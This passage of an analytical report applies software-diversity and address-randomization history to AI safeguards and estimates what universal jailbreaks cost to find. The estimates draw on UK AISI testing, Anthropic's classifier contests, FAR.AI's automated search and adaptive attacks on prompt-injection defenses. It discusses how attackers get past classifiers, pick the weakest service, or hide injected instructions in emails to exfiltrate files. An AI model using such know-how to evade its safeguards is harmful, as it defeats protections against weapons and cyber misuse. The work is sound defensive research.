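*Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) argued for making copies of ordinary software different from one another. Manufacturers try to make all copies of a program identical, so an attack that works on one machine will probably work on thousands of others. If attackers had to design each intrusion for a particular machine, only sites with valuable information would be worth attacking, and those sites could use stronger protection.

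Forrest and colleagues proposed varying the copies of a program automatically, so that programmers wouldn't have to write it many times. Programming languages leave many details open, such as where a program keeps its data in memory. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, can choose these details at random without changing what the program does.

To test the idea, they modified the compiler gcc to add a random amount of unused space to larger blocks of temporary memory. This defeated a known attack on a Linux printing program, because the attack relied on the exact distance between two items in memory. Two test programs ran about as fast as before. But the compiler chose from only eight amounts, between 8 and 64 bytes. If an exploit depends on just one of these choices, an attacker who can keep trying needs at most eight attempts.

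### The argument over monoculture

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft had made computing vulnerable in the same way as a monoculture, a region growing a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Windows made up 94% of consumer client software sales in the United States in 2002, so a worm's author could predict much about the computers it would reach. Spare computers don't help against such a worm if they have the same flaw. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to encourage the use of several operating systems.

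The report was controversial, partly because the trade association that published it included competitors of Microsoft, as Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003) noted. Geer lost his job at the security firm @Stake, which said that it had not approved the report.

Other critics objected to the cost. Carroll (2003) argued in *CCIA Microsoft report* that the savings from standard equipment can outweigh the risks of monoculture. A company with several operating systems needs staff who understand each one and can keep it up to date. Rich (2010) added in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* that variety lowers the risk of one catastrophic failure but gives attackers more places to try.

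Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, and each operating system has a 10% chance per year of a flaw that lets attackers take over every computer that runs it. If the company uses one system, it has a 10% chance of losing all 1,000 computers. If it uses ten systems on 100 computers each, and their flaws are independent, the chance of losing all of them falls to one in ten billion, but the chance of losing at least 100 rises to 65%. The expected loss is 100 computers per year in both cases. Using ten systems is better for a company that could survive losing 100 computers but not 1,000, but worse if an intruder on any computer can read the company's secrets.

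Users of rare systems may also be safer because common products make more attractive targets, as Freedom to Tinker's *Monoculture* (2004) pointed out. This benefit would shrink if many people switched to the same alternative. Bruce Schneier, who had helped write the 2003 report, still considered monoculture dangerous in *Software Monoculture* (2010), but he thought protecting the systems people already had was even more important.

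In March 2006, Microsoft announced that the next version of Windows, Vista, would randomize some of its internal details, adding variety while keeping a single product. Geer felt vindicated, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

### How address randomization works

Many exploits use a mistake in how a program handles memory to make it run instructions the attacker has chosen. The attacker usually needs to know where those instructions are in memory. Address space layout randomization, or ASLR, hides their address by changing where the operating system puts the program's own code, the libraries it shares with other programs, and the areas where it stores data. The program can still find these parts, but the attacker has to guess where they are.

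If b bits of an address are unknown, there are 2^b possible positions. The number of guesses an attacker needs depends on whether the layout changes between guesses:

- **The layout stays the same.** The attacker can rule out each wrong guess and needs (2^b + 1)/2 guesses on average, or about 2^(b−1).
- **The layout changes after every guess.** A position that was wrong last time may now be right, so each guess has a 1 in 2^b chance and the attacker needs 2^b on average.

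Even constant reshuffling therefore only doubles the attacker's work, which is the same benefit as adding one unknown bit.

The last column of this table assumes 300 guesses per second. *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024), a study of ASLR in Linux, macOS and Windows, describes this rate as realistic.

| Unknown bits | Average guesses, fixed layout | Average guesses, changing layout | Time against a changing layout |
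|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 3.6 minutes |
| 19 | 262,144 | 524,288 | 29 minutes |
| 28.8 | 234 million | 467 million | 18 days |
| 40 | 550 billion | 1.1 trillion | 116 years |

ASLR hardly changes F. The attacker can use the same exploit on every machine but has to find a different secret number on each one. In the cost formula, this lowers s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the number has 16 unknown bits and each guess costs a thousandth of a cent, finding it costs about 33 to 66 cents per machine.

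### Breaking 16 bits in 216 seconds

Early versions of ASLR ran on computers with 32-bit addresses and could randomize only a few of those bits. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) studied PaX, a security add-on for Linux, in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*. PaX couldn't easily change the last 12 bits of an address, because the computer manages memory in blocks of 4,096 bytes. It also left the first four bits unchanged so that programs could still reserve large stretches of memory. That left 16 bits to randomize in the location of the area that holds shared libraries.

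The researchers added a flaw modeled on a real one to a copy of the Apache web server, then attacked it. Each wrong guess crashed one of Apache's worker processes, but Apache started a replacement with the same layout, so the attacker could rule out that guess. In ten trials, the attack took an average of 216 seconds, ranging from 29 to 810.

A critic on the security mailing list Dailydave called the conditions unrealistically favorable. The attack seemed to have run over a local network, where connections are about a hundred times faster than over the internet, and Apache allowed 150 connections at once. If the whole attack took a hundred times longer, it would take six hours on average, which is still short enough for someone who wants to break into one particular server.

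A delay of a few minutes per machine might not stop a worm, because every infected computer can attack others. The Slammer worm infected 75,000 database servers, according to Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Address Space Layout Randomization*. If every infected machine took 216 seconds to infect one more, the total would double every 216 seconds and reach 75,000 in about an hour. Real worms also need time to find targets, but Shacham and colleagues likewise concluded that 16 bits of randomness would slow a worm only slightly.

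Wrong guesses reveal the attack because they make the program crash. A monitor could shut the server down after ten crashes in a minute, but then anyone could take a website offline by crashing it on purpose. An attacker could also stay below the limit. At nine guesses a minute, searching a fixed 16-bit layout takes two and a half days on average, while a 40-bit layout would take more than 100,000 years. The monitor therefore works only if the layout has enough unknown bits to make slow guessing impractical.

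### More bits, and ways around them

Shacham and colleagues expected computers with 64-bit addresses to solve the problem by providing at least 40 random bits. *The Illusion of Randomness* found that real systems provide fewer. On Linux, the main parts of a program usually had at least 28.8 bits. On Windows 11, a program's own code had only about 17 bits and moved only when the computer restarted. On a Mac with an Apple processor, that code had about 11.6 bits, or roughly 3,000 possible positions.

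Linux's memory layout has also become less random. Its developers began to group memory into larger blocks to improve performance, and larger blocks have fewer possible starting positions. In a version from 2023, libraries larger than two megabytes had only 19 random bits. In a test, an attack on a known flaw in sudo, a program that gives users administrator rights, needed about 556,000 attempts on average. That is close to the 2^19 that the formula predicts when the layout changes each time. One copy took about 33 minutes, and eight copies running at once took four minutes.

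This attacker already had access to the machine, and ASLR is only one of several protections against such attacks. But the result shows that a change unrelated to security can make exploits much easier to reuse. The researchers want important parts of memory to have at least 24 random bits, and preferably 30 or more. At 300 guesses a second, trying every 30-bit value would take about 41 days.

Extra bits don't help if a second flaw reveals where something is. PaX moves each area of memory as a single block, so an attacker who learns one address can work out every other address in that area. A leak from one area sometimes helps with another. On Linux, someone who learns an address in the heap, where a program keeps much of its data, has only 13 bits left to guess to find the program's code. At 300 guesses a second, this reduces the search from 18 days to 27 seconds.

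Frequent reshuffling helps more against leaks than against guessing. It makes a leaked address useless once the layout changes, but it only doubles the work of an attacker who has to guess.

### Making pirated copies fail

ASLR depends on attackers being unable to read the memory of the computer they are attacking. Software pirates can read it because they own the computer, so the variation has to be in the program itself.

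Selling every customer a different copy would be one way to stop an exploit from spreading, but software is cheap to distribute because all copies are the same. Different copies also make support harder, since a company has to know which version crashed before it can work out why. *Run-Time Randomization to Mitigate Tampering* (Anckaert, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2007) proposes a compromise in which everyone receives the same program, but it runs differently on different computers. The program contains several versions of an important piece of code and chooses between them using details such as the time or the computer's hardware.

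They wanted to limit how many people the first crack would work for and how long it would last, but didn't expect to prevent it. For example, a program could use one license check in 90% of cases and another in the rest. Someone who removed only the first check might think the program was fully cracked and publish the crack. If the choice of check depended on the hardware, the crack would keep failing for one user in ten, which could also damage the cracker's reputation.

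The trick is less effective if crackers test their work, because testing on twenty randomly chosen computers gives them an 88% chance of encountering the second check at least once. They can also record all of a program's input and replay it, which removes the apparent randomness but can take a lot of memory. If they remove all the checks, the cracked program works for everyone.

### Discs that carry their own protection

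A film studio can change the protection on each new film. In *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (2003), Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues proposed putting a small security program on each disc. The player would run this program in a virtual machine, a simple simulated computer that is the same in every player. The program could check the player for signs of tampering and block playback if it found any.

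After every break, studios could put an improved program on their next discs without making existing players useless. They could also hide marks in the picture that would identify the player a pirate had used, then block that player from showing future films.

Kocher and colleagues also wanted to give the security work to the people who would benefit from it. Manufacturers paid for the security of DVD players but lost nothing when pirates broke it. Some players let customers bypass regional restrictions by pressing a secret sequence of buttons, which probably made those players more attractive. Studios had a stronger reason to pay for good protection, as did the researchers' company, Cryptography Research, which held patents on the technology and sold advice on such systems.

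The proposal became the basis of BD+, an extra layer of protection that some studios began using on Blu-ray discs in 2007. By March 2008, the company SlySoft was selling software that removed it. Studios put new BD+ programs on later discs, and SlySoft updated its software in response. As with Denuvo, attackers had to redo some of their work, but each break still exposed every copy of a release. Kocher and colleagues had warned that their system couldn't stop people from recording what a screen displays or from sharing copied films online.

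### Code that keeps changing

A program with an internet connection can change after it is installed. *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (Abrath, Coppens and colleagues, 2020) describes ASPIRE, a system for apps that are always online, such as those that stream films. ASPIRE removes important pieces of code from the app and keeps them on a server. The app downloads each piece when needed and puts it at a random place in memory. The server can later make the app replace a piece with a different version.

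An attacker who has worked out how one version behaves may have to start again with the next. The researchers designed ASPIRE to deter attackers who want money. It succeeds if the repeated work costs more than the attacker expects to earn, or if it delays a crack until the company has made a healthy profit.

The app still has to download the code before running it, so an attacker can save a copy and try to keep using the old version. To prevent this, the server needs to check that the app is running the latest code and refuse to continue if it isn't. ASPIRE therefore can't protect an app that works offline.

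### What adaptive testing found

AI companies could use similar moving-target defenses, which vary over time or between copies. For example, they could screen each request with a classifier chosen at random from several, or replace the classifier every week. This would limit reuse only if a jailbreak that gets past one classifier usually fails against the others.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason for doubt. The researchers, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defenses with attacks they adapted to each one. Most developers had tested their defenses only with fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose methods, and many had reported attack success rates near zero.

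Some of the defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks, but most were for prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI model reads for a user, such as an email. The instructions might tell the model to send the user's private files to the attacker.

| Defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasizes the user's original task | Over 95% |
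| RPO | Adds text designed to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Uses a separate classifier | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests the incoming text with a secret word | Got past it in every case |
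| MELON | Compares the model's actions with those in a hidden second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Fixed tests had made some of these defenses look almost perfect. MetaSecAlign stopped 98% of the attacks in a standard test set but only 4% of the adaptive ones. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked a selection of the defenses and collectively succeeded in every scenario. In a subset of scenarios where the researchers compared the participants with their automated search, the search succeeded in 69%.

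The success rates aren't directly comparable, because the tests differed from one defense to another. Nasr and colleagues also allowed themselves plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how few resources an attacker would need. In the tests of separate classifiers, the automated attacker could see how confident the classifier was, which a commercial service may not reveal. A defense that failed these tests could therefore still take a lot of resources to break in practice. The results are even weaker evidence about the layered safeguards that companies have built for newer models such as Fable 5.

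### Why different filters can fail together

Nasr and colleagues combined several classifiers and still got past every one. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard differ somewhat in size and training data, but each is a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. Filters with such similar training may well miss the same attacks.

Data Sentinel and MELON resemble ASLR more closely, because each relies on something hidden from the attacker. An ASLR exploit fails if the attacker guesses the wrong address. But attacks on Data Sentinel worked without revealing its secret word, and most attacks on MELON worked even when the attacker knew nothing about the hidden second run. Making a secret longer or changing it more often doesn't protect against an exploit that works whatever the secret is.

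Suppose a company trains ten classifiers and picks one at random for each request. If a jailbreak gets past only one of them, it works on 10% of attempts, and an attacker needs ten attempts on average. That would be a nuisance to someone who needs answers to thousands of requests or loses an account after each failure, but an attacker who needs only one success could try again. Now suppose 60% of the jailbreaks that get past one classifier also get past the other nine, while the rest work on only one. Someone who copies a randomly chosen jailbreak will then succeed on 64% of first attempts.

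The company could instead assign one classifier permanently to each account. A published jailbreak that beats only one classifier would then fail for nine accounts in ten, no matter how often their owners tried it. But an attacker could use one account to test attempts against the same classifier, or cheaply open more accounts until one had the classifier that the jailbreak beats. Permanent assignment limits the spread of a jailbreak better than random selection for each request, but it makes the jailbreak easier to find in the first place.

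Rotating classifiers can also bring back old weaknesses. If a developer retrains one classifier to block a newly reported jailbreak, another classifier chosen at random may still let it through. The developer would have to test every classifier against every known jailbreak and repair any that failed. Critics of software diversity described the same maintenance problem in 2003.

### Variety within a service and between services

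Variety protects a service best when an attacker has to defeat all the versions at once. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues) describes software that sends the same input to several versions of a program and watches for differences in their behavior. If the versions have no weaknesses in common, an exploit that takes over one will not take over the others, and the difference reveals the attack. The defense doesn't depend on keeping anything secret.

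An AI company could do something similar by answering a request only if all of its classifiers approve it. But this would also block more harmless requests. If each of ten classifiers wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they will block about 4.9%. The company would also have to run ten classifiers on every request.

Variety between competing services helps jailbreakers, because they can choose the weakest service. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting past any one safeguard, and success against one doesn't change the odds against the others. If a single service makes every request pass five such safeguards, the attacker has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting past all of them. If five services have one safeguard each, the attacker has a 67% chance of getting past at least one. The Boko Haram teams that Antonia Juelich interviewed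 tried another model when one refused. Switching works only if the other model is capable enough for the task.

An attacker who hides a prompt injection in a web page can't choose which AI service a visitor will use to read it. If ten services each have a tenth of the users, and the injection works on only one, nine in ten visitors are safe from it. Geer and colleagues' argument therefore applies to this kind of attack much as it did to Windows worms.

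## What does it cost to find a universal jailbreak?

An attacker who can choose between AI services will look for the one whose safeguards take the least time and money to break. For a universal jailbreak, most of that time and money is the discovery cost, F. Researchers have estimated F from the hours experts need, contests with cash prizes, and the bill for an automated search. The results run from ten minutes to thousands of hours, and from $58 to more than $14,000. They vary partly because the safeguards differ and partly because the studies used different measurement methods.

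### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, employs specialists who attack AI models and report what they find to the developers. By the end of 2025, they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Jailbreaking was getting harder, though. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Davies's team at AISI needed about ten minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the second's, a roughly fortyfold increase. Biological misuse is one of the areas that developers defend most heavily.

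Davies said that his team used a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes leave out the work somebody else did to find it. In the cost formula, the team was a copier and bore almost none of F. The comparison therefore shows, at least in part, that the later model's developer had blocked known methods. Blocking them is still a large gain for the defender, because it removes the easiest option for people who could never find a jailbreak themselves.

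The time also depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. Davies's team took about five hours to break one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A screenshot of a rude or reckless answer may have taken only ten minutes to get, so it is little evidence of how hard the model is to break for biological misuse. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

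Davies attributes these differences to how much each company invests in safeguards, and much less to how capable its models are. In a jailbreaking competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, scores on a science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted. Panfilov and colleagues found a closer link between capability and resistance, but their attackers were also models, which varied in capability too.

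Hours are a rough measure, as Davies said. Luck alone can make search times differ widely. If a search is equally likely to succeed in any hour and takes seven hours on average, about 5% of searches will end within 22 minutes and another 5% will take longer than 21 hours. The search times for two equally well-defended models would then differ by a factor of ten or more in nearly one comparison out of five, and by forty or more in about one out of twenty.

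The cost also depends on the attacker's experience. At $100 an hour, seven hours cost $700, but the AISI team had spent two years learning to find jailbreaks. A newcomer would have to learn first or hire somebody who already knows how.

In 2026 cybersecurity tests, AISI's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the changes worked.

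The next model, GPT-5.6, did no better in tests before its launch. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's safety report, writes that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and blocked the ones AISI reported. AISI expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

### Prizes for jailbreaks

A company can also offer a prize and measure how much effort people put in before someone wins. Anthropic did this with a defense it calls constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of what the model may and may not help with. A language model uses the list to write many example conversations, and Anthropic trains its classifiers on them.

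Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report the first contest in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They invited 405 people to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 made a serious attempt. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

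Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One participant seemed to succeed, but only because a software bug kept sending text for a short while after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count this as a failure of the classifier, though the distinction wouldn't have mattered to a real attacker.

A contest without a winner gives only a lower bound on F. Suppose every hour of effort has the same small chance of success, and a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours on average. About 5% of the time, nobody will find one in 3,000 hours of effort. So 3,000 hours without a success rule out, with 95% confidence, only averages below about 1,000 hours.

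The classifiers in this contest were also a prototype that blocked too many harmless requests to be suitable for ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In a test of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, 4.4% got past this version, compared with 86% when the model was protected only by its own training.

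In February 2025, Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and invited the public to attack it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the project, reports that the 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal.

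There was one success in 3,700 hours, and most of those hours belonged to people who failed. The winning entry came from a team of two, who could have spent at most 336 hours between them in the week. The 3,700-hour total gives defenders a fair guide to how long a system will withstand a crowd of attackers, but it greatly overstates F for a skilled attacker.

Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four, or about $15 per hour of work across all participants. Few specialists would work for that, so many participants presumably took part for the challenge or the credit. The prize money is therefore a poor estimate of what it would cost to hire people for the same work.

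Two features of the demonstration made the attack easier. Participants could see almost at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, although it could have retrained them as soon as it saw a new method.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic made its classifiers harder to fool while using less computing. The older design checked questions and answers separately, so it could miss a harmful answer that looked innocent without its question. The new one reads them together. To save computing, a very small classifier first checks signals that the protected model already produces while it writes, then passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier.

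Anthropic tested four designs in contests with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. In this table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model, and universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Design | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Of these, universal | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
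|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final design | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The four universal jailbreaks for the older design took an average of 27 hours to find, according to the people who found them. The one for the second design took 100 hours. Contestants spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found only one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours.

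The savings in computing are large and easy to verify. The refusal rate on real traffic also stayed low, at 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but the newest changes account for little of that improvement, because their own version of the older design already refused only 0.073%. At 0.05%, a service with ten million requests a day would block 5,000 of them, most of them probably harmless.

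The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker, because contestants made far fewer attempts on it. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. They would produce no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time. The later contest also used new questions and offered higher rewards for the most general methods. The final design may well be stronger, but one contest of this size isn't enough to establish that.

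The zeros in the table also apply only to the contestants. Experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the third design, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### The bill for an automated search

FAR.AI, the safety nonprofit that Adam Gleave runs, measured F in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 candidates. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

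They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every candidate on every request against four models would have taken more than two million requests, so they tested in three stages:

1. Each candidate faced eight requests per domain. It stayed in the running for a domain if it worked on at least four of them.
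2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining candidates faced all 72 requests. Those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks for that model and domain.

The first stage needed only 240,000 requests for all four models and removed most of the candidates that didn't work.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
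|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

Experience greatly reduced the number of candidates that had to be tested against the two weaker models. Someone who picks random candidates for Grok 4.5 has to test about 16 on average before one works in at least one domain. With the expert's candidates, it takes one or two. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number falls from about 56 to about two.

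An automated grader scored the answers. On 600 examples that human reviewers also judged, it counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and 23.6% of the successful ones as failures. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. A few of the zeros could in principle be wrong too, although reviewers found no missed successes in a sample of 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

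The grader didn't check whether the answers were correct, and some jailbreaks make a model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so defenders can't count on the loss.

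### From an average to a price

The $58 and $278 are averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on each model by the number of jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. An attacker who needs one jailbreak for one domain would stop much earlier but would also want to be sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore modeled an attacker who gives each candidate a short test, runs a long test on those that pass, and stops at the first one that passes both:

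**cost = price per attempt × [K1 + s̄(Kstat − K1)] × (candidates / expected confirmed successes) × redundancy factor**

K1 and Kstat are the numbers of requests in the short and long tests, and s̄ is the average chance that a candidate passes the short test. The term in square brackets is the number of attempts the attacker makes on a typical candidate, and the fraction after it is the number of candidates the attacker has to test.

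FAR.AI set K1 at 8 and Kstat at 103. Kstat comes from a standard statistical calculation. With 103 requests, an attacker who requires convincing evidence of a success rate above 75% has a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works on exactly 75% of requests, and an 80% chance of accepting one that works on 85%.

In an invented example, each attempt costs $0.05, s̄ is 0.05, the redundancy factor is 2, and 10 of 1,000 candidates are expected to pass both tests.

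- Attempts per candidate: 8 + 0.05 × (103 − 8) = 12.75
- Cost per candidate: 12.75 × $0.05 = $0.6375
- Candidates per success: 1,000 / 10 = 100, for a cost of $63.75
- With the redundancy factor: $63.75 × 2 = **$127.50**

Without the short test, the attacker would make 103 attempts on every candidate and spend $1,030.

The redundancy factor raises the price when the working candidates are similar. Timm and colleagues argue that ten versions of one idea amount to a single weakness, which is harder to find than ten separate ones. This is questionable, because someone who draws candidates at random from the same pool will find the first success just as soon whether or not the ten are alike. The similarity matters more after discovery, when a single fix may close all ten. Without the redundancy factor, the invented attacker pays $63.75.

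The table shows the modeled costs, with the cost of skipping the short test in parentheses.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 ($719) | $307 ($3,300) | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 ($838) | $393 ($2,800) | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
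| Explosives | $164 ($925) | $316 ($1,900) | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 ($954) | $581 ($6,200) | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, but the modeled cost is $206. The $24 appears to be an average like the $58, but for one domain. The announcement also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, which conflicts with the biology row of the technical results.

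The exact costs depend on the assumptions. A stricter long test can make all of them several times higher, and a different short test changes them too. Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest in every variation that Timm and colleagues tried.

### Why biology is different

For Grok 4.5, the domain mattered as much as the company. A universal jailbreak for chemical weapons cost about $102 to find, while FAR.AI found none for biological weapons. This fits Davies's report of five hours and ten minutes on the same model.

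FAR.AI also sent each model the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how many the service blocked before the model began to answer. Grok's service blocked more than 80% of the biological requests, 39% of the chemical ones, and none of those about explosives or cyberattacks. Gemini's service blocked nearly all of the biological requests and almost none of the others. Both companies seem to have designed these filters mainly for biological requests.

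The protection can also be quite new. Ten of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

A service can also resist attacks without blocking most requests early. GPT-5.6 Sol's service rejected less than 3% of the chemical requests before the model started, yet no candidate counted as universal in that domain. Its other safeguards, including the model's own refusals, must have stopped the rest.

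### What "over $14,200" means

When a search finds nothing, the expected number of successes in the formula is zero, which makes the cost infinite. Timm and colleagues replaced the zero with about three, because if the pool had contained three or more working candidates on average, the search would have found one at least 95% of the time. For the same reason, 3,000 hours without a success are compatible with an average of 1,000 hours per success.

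The resulting $14,200 depends on how much FAR.AI tested, and twice as many failed candidates would roughly double it. The figure is the same for every model and domain without a success, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is harder to break than Grok 4.5 in biology.

It also applies only to searches in which all the candidates are fixed in advance. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt, because they were too expensive to run on so many candidates. Gleave said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest one possible. Nasr and colleagues had already shown how much adaptation can matter, and AISI used an adaptive automated search to beat two deployed classifiers.

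GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case because experts and an automated search have both tested it. FAR.AI's bound for cyberattacks is $14,200. AISI's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks before the launch, some within hours, and ten hours at $200 an hour would cost $2,000. The results are compatible, since OpenAI had blocked the jailbreaks AISI reported by the time FAR.AI tested the model. But they suggest that skilled people who adapt to what they see can succeed for much less than $14,200.

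The two groups may also have meant different things by "universal". A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests passes FAR.AI's test. If an attacker tried it once on each of the eight questions in Anthropic's contests, and the results were independent, it would work on all eight only 10% of the time. To work on all eight half the time, it would have to work on about 92% of requests. An attacker with a long project may need a jailbreak closer to Anthropic's standard, though retries would help.

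### Costs missing from the bill

FAR.AI counted only what the AI companies charge for answering requests. It assumed that the attacker already had FAR.AI's software, so its figure leaves out the months of work behind the search. The figure also leaves out the accounts an attacker would lose along the way.

An attacker could spend more on accounts than on requests. In the hypothetical case above, $127.50 pays for 2,550 harmful requests. If the company closes each account after 50 of them, the attacker needs 51 accounts. Passing an American phone check for each one, at 26 cents, would add about $13. If each account required a new identity document at $100, the documents would add $5,100, forty times the price of the requests.

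A charge on each attempt or account therefore raises F as well as c, because finding a jailbreak takes so many attempts.

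## How far, and for how long, can a jailbreak be reused?

If a jailbreak costs $5,000 to find, using it to get a thousand answers reduces that cost to $5 per answer. Its finder can use it on other requests, share it with other people, try it on other models, or save it for later. A jailbreak may be reusable in some of these ways but not others. For example, one that works on every request to a particular model may fail on all other models.

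### Other requests

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 by how far they get past its classifiers, which are meant to block harmful requests and many that look similar but are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this second group the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

- A **minor jailbreak** gets an answer to something in the safety margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous request, but to nothing clearly harmful.
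- A **narrow harmful jailbreak** gets the model to do one specific harmful thing.
- A **universal jailbreak** unblocks a whole class of harmful behavior.

In cybersecurity, the safety margin covers work such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Writing ransomware is clearly harmful. Much of the work in between, such as writing exploits, is routine for professional security testers, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to confirm who is asking.

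The categories therefore depend on where the company draws its lines. In June 2026, Anthropic described the government's evidence against Fable 5 as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". After studying Amazon's report, Anthropic classed every jailbreak reported so far as minor. Someone who considers any help with finding flaws harmful could class the same bypass as a narrow harmful jailbreak.

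Researchers have measured reuse across requests better than other kinds of reuse, because they can try one jailbreak on a long list of questions. In FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues found that universal jailbreaks from the random search mostly worked in only one of the five domains. The ones an expert built worked in three or more domains much more often.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a better-defended service. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, ran the AI Security Institute's automated search against the company's own deployed classifiers. A single run produced 135 variants of a jailbreak. The researchers picked one at random for each question, and between 92% and 100% of the questions got past the classifier, depending on the model. The output of one search could therefore be reused for nearly all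 the questions, but there were only 25, all about biology.

### When a universal jailbreak pays for itself

Suppose a universal jailbreak costs U to find and c per use, while a bespoke jailbreak costs B for each answer. A project that needs n answers costs U + cn with the universal jailbreak and Bn with bespoke ones. The universal jailbreak is cheaper when

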